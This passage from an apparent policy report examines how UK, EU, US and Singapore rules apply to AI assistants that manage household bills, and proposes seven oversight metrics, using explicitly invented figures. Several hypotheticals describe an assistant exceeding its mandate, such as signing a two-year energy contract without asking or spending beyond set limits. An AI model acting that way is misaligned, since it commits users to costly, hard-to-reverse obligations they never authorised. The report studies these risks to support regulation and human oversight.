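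Muse launched in Britain eight days later. The CMA responded with its advice to consumers, and the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on the same day. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) is the fullest account of what the FCA expects. The FCA wants regulated firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and what controls they need in real time and under stress. A firm's senior managers remain responsible even if the firm bought the system from someone else.

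The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use agents to deal with them. A bank should work out how it will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept payments from agents.

A company needs the FCA's authorisation if its assistant carries out regulated activities, even if it calls itself a technology company. These activities may include payment services, credit broking and financial advice. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that a product may need authorisation later as it gains new functions. For example, an assistant that only compares loans might later start arranging them.

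The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), issued on 19 October and revised on 1 December, gives examples of good and poor practice. They come from the FCA's supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test products. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that, by the end of November, the regulator was emphasising that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

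*The Mills Review*, a review of AI in retail finance for the FCA, had already raised the idea of limited authority in July. It found that people would adopt AI finance agents only once trust, control and access were right. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it also said that people should be able to give agents authority that is bounded, revocable and verifiable, and that firms should be able to identify both the agent and the person behind it. The UK has no definition of an agent's identity, and the review warned that rival private standards might not work together.

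### Other jurisdictions

The UK relies on several regulators to apply general law, while the EU also has a dedicated AI Act. Ashurst notes that the DRCF expects this difference to affect the compliance plans of companies operating in both markets.

The United States has no general federal law on AI assistants. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as a provider falsely advertising that its assistant always asks before paying. A draft bill, the *AI AGENT Act*, would go further. The summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) argues that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". It also presents the bill as a way for start-ups to compete with the largest technology companies.

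In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy in advance, to make named people accountable, and to require human approval at important points, including before irreversible actions. It is mainly for organisations that deploy agents, so its advice about staff supervision is hard for a householder to apply.

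| Jurisdiction | Main approach | What it offers the householder | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | General law, applied by several regulators | Fair treatment by the provider, and authorisation for some financial services | No common measures of how well assistants stay within limits or undo mistakes |
| EU | General law plus the AI Act | Similar consumer rights, and stronger product liability for some losses | The strictest AI duties don't cover ordinary shopping |
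| United States | General consumer law and state laws | Action against false promises | The proposed duty to act for the user is only a draft |
| Singapore | Voluntary framework for agents | Advice to seek approval before irreversible actions | Nobody has to follow it |

### Whether Article 22 covers decisions people hand over

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right appears to fit AI assistants, though lawmakers mainly had in mind organisations that make decisions about people, such as a lender that rejects an application without anyone reading it.

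Suppose the household's assistant signs a two-year energy contract without asking. No person made the decision, and the contract has a legal effect on the householder, so Article 22 of the GDPR, read literally, could cover it. The householder's private use of the assistant falls outside the GDPR, but the regulation can still apply to the company that supplies the means for processing the householder's data.

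Even if Article 22 applies, it gives the householder little protection. It allows automated decisions when the person has given explicit consent or when the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the company. A provider could argue that the householder signed up for such decisions. The householder would then have the right to have someone at the provider step in, to give their own view and to contest the decision. But the provider can't release the householder from a contract with the energy supplier, and an employee who reviews the tariff knows less about the household than the householder does.

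The householder has a better claim under Article 22 if the supplier's own software refuses them the cheap tariff after an automatic credit check. In that case an organisation has made a decision about a person, even though an assistant submitted the application.

The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *SCHUFA* (2023) might extend the article to recommendations. The court held that a credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. An assistant's ranking can have the same influence over a householder who always accepts the top tariff. However, the lenders were deciding about someone else, and no court appears to have extended the reasoning to people who, like the householder, are deciding for themselves.

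The UK has replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more automated decisions but keeps rights to information, human intervention and challenge. The new test is whether a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision. With an assistant, that person is usually the user, who may approve a contract in eight seconds. Chan reports that the ICO expects agents to make more decisions without meaningful human involvement and is preparing a statutory code on the subject. The code should specify whether a user's hurried approval counts as meaningful involvement.

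### Whether Article 14 covers household assistants

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to the problems of delegation. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop the system safely.

This would suit the household-bills assistant well, but the article applies only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not choosing an energy tariff, even for someone who would struggle to pay for a bad one. The Act's definition of a "deployer" also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so householders don't have the duties it places on organisations that use high-risk systems.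 It is sensible not to fine householders for supervising an assistant badly, but the exclusion leaves no organisation on the user's side with a duty to supervise.

Companies don't yet have to comply with Article 14, even for the systems it covers. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Other parts of the Act don't depend on a system being high-risk. For example, an assistant that phones a supplier must generally make clear that it is an AI.

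Article 14 would also leave a gap if legislators extended it to household assistants. A system's recommendation is simple to reverse if nobody has followed it, but once an assistant has signed a contract, whether the householder can reverse it depends on the supplier and the date. Regulators therefore need to ask what happens after the assistant acts, as well as whether someone can stop it.

### Seven questions for a provider

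Regulators could ask every provider the same seven questions about scope and reversibility, and ask for evidence that the provider can collect. The answers in the table are invented and describe a provider whose assistant manages bills for 2 million households.

| Question | Evidence the provider could supply | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the assistant exceed its mandate? | Share of actions outside the mandate, with a separate figure for those that spend, sign or send | 0.06% of all actions, but 2% of those that spend, sign or send |
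| What can it do if the householder changes no settings? | Default limits on money, time, data and type of action, and how many people keep them | £200 a purchase, no end date, whole inbox; 85% keep these limits |
| How quickly can the householder stop it? | Time from the request until the last action, including actions by other agents | Usually 5 seconds, but 9 hours or more in 1% of cases |
| What can someone undo, and for how long? | Share of actions that someone can reverse, by number and by value, with the deadlines | 95% by number and 32% by value, mostly within 14 days |
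| How often does undoing an action work? | Full recoveries as a share of attempts, and as a share of all mistakes | 90% of attempts, but 36% of mistakes |
| How long do mistakes go unnoticed? | Typical delay, and the share that people notice before the deadline | Median of 6 days for reported mistakes; 40% of all mistakes noticed in time |
| How many people can one fault affect? | Number who receive an update before the provider could find a fault and withdraw it | All 2 million |

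**Exceeding the mandate.** The two figures in the first answer come from the same records. Suppose the provider examines 10,000 actions, of which 9,700 only read something, such as a bill, and 300 spend money, sign an agreement or send a message. The assistant exceeded its mandate six times, all among the 300. That is 0.06 per cent of all actions but 2 per cent of those that matter most. A household whose assistant takes 50 such actions a year should expect about one of them to be unauthorised.

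Six cases in 300 are also too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could plausibly be about 1 to 4 per cent, so the regulator should ask for the counts as well as the percentage. It should also ask who decided what counted as unauthorised. A provider that uses its own AI model to label the actions may miss the same cases the assistant missed. Test households with written limits, such as "ask before signing for more than a year", would give the regulator a clearer standard.

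A provider could lower its rate of unauthorised actions by widening the assistant's default limits, without improving the assistant. If the standard mandate lets the assistant "manage all household finances", almost nothing falls outside it. The regulator therefore has to consider the rate together with the default limits.

**Default limits.** If 85 per cent of householders never change the default settings, the provider has in effect decided what most people's assistants may do. The regulator could ask why the limit is £200 when, say, nine in ten requested purchases cost less than £60, and why the assistant's authority has no end date. It should also ask whether the bank enforces the spending limit or the provider only instructs the model to stay within it.

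**Stopping the assistant.** Stopping time should run from when the householder presses the stop button to when the last action ends. In the invented case, the assistant stops in seconds, but it has sometimes already asked another company's agent to make a payment that evening, and cancelling the assistant's token doesn't cancel the payment. An average would hide these delays because 99 per cent of cases are quick. Testers should press the button during a switch between suppliers as well as when the assistant is idle, and check that the household still has an energy contract afterwards.

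**Reversible actions.** Suppose that 100 purchases include 95 that cost £10 each and can be cancelled, and five that cost £400 each and can't. People can cancel 95 per cent of the purchases, but these account for only 32 per cent of the money spent (£950 of £2,950). A provider could raise the 95 per cent figure by having the assistant make more small purchases. The regulator should also ask providers to list separately any actions whose effects aren't mainly financial, such as sending a medical letter to the wrong company.

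**Successful reversals.** In the same example, an audit of the provider's records finds 250 mistakes. Householders notice 100 in time to try to reverse them, and 90 of those attempts restore everything they lost. They notice another 50 too late, and learn of the last 100 only from the audit. The provider can truthfully report that 90 per cent of attempted reversals succeed, although the householders fully recovered from only 36 per cent of the mistakes.

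**Delay in noticing.** The 36 per cent is the 40 per cent of mistakes noticed in time multiplied by the 90 per cent success rate. As with the formula for unrecovered loss, telling people about mistakes sooner would help more than improving refunds. A median delay of six days against a 14-day deadline can falsely reassure a regulator, because the median leaves out every mistake nobody reported. To estimate those, the provider has to audit a random sample of actions, including ones that drew no complaint.

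**Exposure to one fault.** Suppose an update causes one household in 1,000 to get a bad contract each week, and the provider needs two weeks to find the problem. If all 2 million households receive the update at once, about 4,000 get a bad contract. If only 1 per cent receive it at first, about 40 do. Releasing it to only 200 households would probably be too cautious, because there would be a 67 per cent chance that none of them got a bad contract in two weeks, in which case the provider would not find the problem.

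Wiggin reports that the DRCF has suggested releasing capabilities in steps so that companies can monitor them. This helps with faults in an update but not with those that start elsewhere, such as when a supplier changes its price page and the model misreads it. The provider should therefore also be able to suspend one kind of action, such as energy switching, without shutting down the whole assistant.

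### Applying the answers to household bills

Given these answers, a regulator would have little reason to stop the assistant comparing tariffs, drafting emails or paying familiar bills up to a limit. But it should not let the assistant sign contracts without asking the user, because two per cent of consequential actions are unauthorised, people notice fewer than half of the mistakes in time, and most of the money goes on purchases they can't reverse.

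The provider could address this by lowering the default limit, giving new mandates an end date, cancelling payments that other agents have yet to make, and sending each householder a notice of any new contract on the day it starts. The notice should include instructions and a deadline for cancelling. After three months, the regulator could repeat its questions to see whether people had recovered from a larger share of mistakes.

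CCIA's *Response to Call for Input*, submitted to a DRCF consultation on consumers and AI, gives reasons for caution about such figures. CCIA, a technology trade association whose members include developers of AI agents, argues that useful measures vary between services, and that problems may increase as a service reaches more people, before companies and users learn to manage them. A rising number of reported mistakes might also mean that the provider has become better at finding them. These are good arguments against setting a universal pass mark now, but weaker arguments against collecting the figures, because without them nobody could tell whether the problems were subsiding.

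### What current statements leave out

The regulators have covered scope better than reversibility. The FCA asks firms how autonomous their systems are, what customers have consented to and what an agent may do. The Mills Review calls for revocable authority, which comes close to asking how quickly people can stop an assistant. The CMA asks businesses to monitor errors and complaints, and to correct problems quickly.

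Judging by the CMA's list of steps for businesses and Albu's account of the FCA's expectations, neither regulator asks providers what share of reversals succeed, how long people have to reverse an action, how many mistakes people notice before the deadline, or how many people one faulty update could affect. The FCA does ask how customers will get support when something goes wrong, but even fast support can't restore a tariff that has closed.

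Users currently have to answer part of the question about reversibility themselves. Business Quarter reports that the FCA encourages consumers to find out what protection they have if an AI-assisted transaction goes wrong. Consumers can ask, but only the provider knows how often its refunds succeed. The FCA also expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of financial information and advice, backed by safeguards. The safeguards matter more, because a disclaimer doesn't limit what the assistant can do.

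### Enforcing the law that exists

The industry argues that regulators should apply current law before anyone writes more. CCIA proposes "legal continuity", under which using an agent does not change whether something is legal. It warns that repeated requests for consent would tire people and make their involvement less valuable where it is needed, which matches the evidence on approval fatigue. It also argues that cooling-off periods should depend on the kind of purchase, not on whether AI made it.

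Others in the industry and government broadly agree. UK Finance (2025), which represents banks, wanted regulators to avoid premature rules and concentrate on what is genuinely uncertain. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* favours the regulators' focus on outcomes over a separate regime for AI, and describes inconsistent and inaccessible support for firms as the bigger problem.

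Applying existing law to AI assistants works well against lies and hidden fees, but less well where a legal protection depends on a person paying attention. A 14-day right to cancel suits a householder who chose the contract and remembers doing so. If an assistant chose it, the householder may not know the contract exists, so the same right protects them less.

CCIA also argues that users who misuse an AI tool should be liable for that misuse. That seems fair for someone who tells an assistant to forge a payslip. It doesn't cover a householder who set a clear one-year limit that the assistant exceeded, because the householder didn't misuse the tool.

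Enforcement probably depends more on getting evidence than on the size of the fines. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider with a worldwide turnover of £2 billion earns an extra £10 million by steering households towards suppliers that pay commission. It could be fined up to £200 million. If the CMA has a 10 per cent chance of proving the steering, a fine above £100 million is enough to make it unprofitable on average. If the chance is only 2 per cent, the fine would have to exceed £500 million, which is more than the law allows. The seven questions would provide some of the evidence about losses that each household barely notices.

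### Adding duties as the stakes rise

The first argument for new law is that agents may not be loyal to their users. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) finds no requirement or standard way for developers to disclose conflicts of interest, and proposes a duty of loyalty for agents that deal with consumers, particularly in areas such as finance and health. Sally Hubbard argues in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* that policymakers have to choose whether agents must mainly represent their users or may serve the companies that deploy them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that injured users have little practical redress also supports new duties.

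Legislators could match these duties to what the assistant does. An assistant that only compares and drafts might need no rules beyond existing law. If an assistant makes small purchases that people can cancel, legislators could require the provider to keep records, offer quick revocation and publish answers to the seven questions. For large or hard-to-reverse commitments, they could also require the provider to obtain a specific confirmation, pay for independent tests and compensate users when the assistant exceeds a clear limit.

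Payment rules could develop in a similar way. Pinsent Masons describes a possible two-part test, in which the customer authorises the agent at the start and someone then checks whether each payment falls within that authorisation. The company deploying the AI might take some responsibility for that check. Shops might also have to verify an agent's authority before completing a sale. A bank could then reject the first payment on the two-year energy contract because the householder's recorded limit was one year, provided the payment message included the contract's length.

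CCIA's own response offers some support for grading. CCIA accepts that human supervision may be appropriate in high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, but says it would be disproportionate for entertainment recommendations. Deciding where extra duties should begin is harder. If they begin at £500, a provider might split a £900 purchase into two. A threshold based on the total committed over a year would cover the split purchase, as well as a £45 monthly contract, which adds up to £540. Money is still an imperfect guide, because £500 matters more to some households than others.

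### Requiring authorisation before launch

The FCA already requires authorisation for some of what assistants do, so the choice is whether to require it for assistants in general. A pre-launch review can catch a fault before anyone loses money, but it also delays the benefits.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assistant would save 2 million households £50 a year each. A six-month review would cost them £50 million in lost savings. If the review has a 20 per cent chance of preventing a fault that would cost each household £60, it is worth £24 million on average, so it does more harm than good. For an assistant that moves pensions for 100,000 people, the review does more good than harm. If the assistant would also save each person £50 a year, a six-month delay would cost them £2.5 million in total, while a 20 per cent chance of preventing a £2,000 loss for each person is worth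 £40 million.

Approval can also go out of date. The provider may change the model a month after the review, and the new version can be worse in some ways. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was worse than its predecessor at staying within its instructions. The regulator couldn't keep up if it reviewed every update, but if it reviewed only the first version, people might have false confidence in later ones. The FCA plans to assess services continuously as they change, and this would help if the FCA had comparable figures from before and after each update.

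| Policy | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce existing law | Investigations, and losses that happen before they finish | Many small losses go undetected, and rights expire before people notice |
| Add duties graded by stakes | Records, tests and compensation, which weigh most on small providers | Providers keep actions just below a threshold, or ask for too many approvals |
| Require authorisation for all assistants | Delay, and fees that favour large companies | The approved version soon changes, or reviewers run out of time |

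Nobody has compared these policies in practice. From the available arguments and evidence, graded duties look best for household assistants, because cancelling a subscription needs less protection than transferring a pension. Existing law should still apply at every level, and authorisation makes sense where one mistake could be large and permanent. The Mills Review reached a similar conclusion for finance. Freshfields (2026) reports that the review considered the current framework a strong foundation, expected autonomous systems to put growing pressure on several parts of it, and recommended "disciplined and progressive" adaptation.

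Regulators can start some of this without new legislation. They can ask the seven questions when providers approach them before a launch, and the FCA could include the questions in its planned Agentic Policy Sprint, which will bring together firms, technology providers and policymakers. Only Parliament can change which activities need the FCA's authorisation. Ofgem will need to be involved in energy switching, whichever policy ministers choose.
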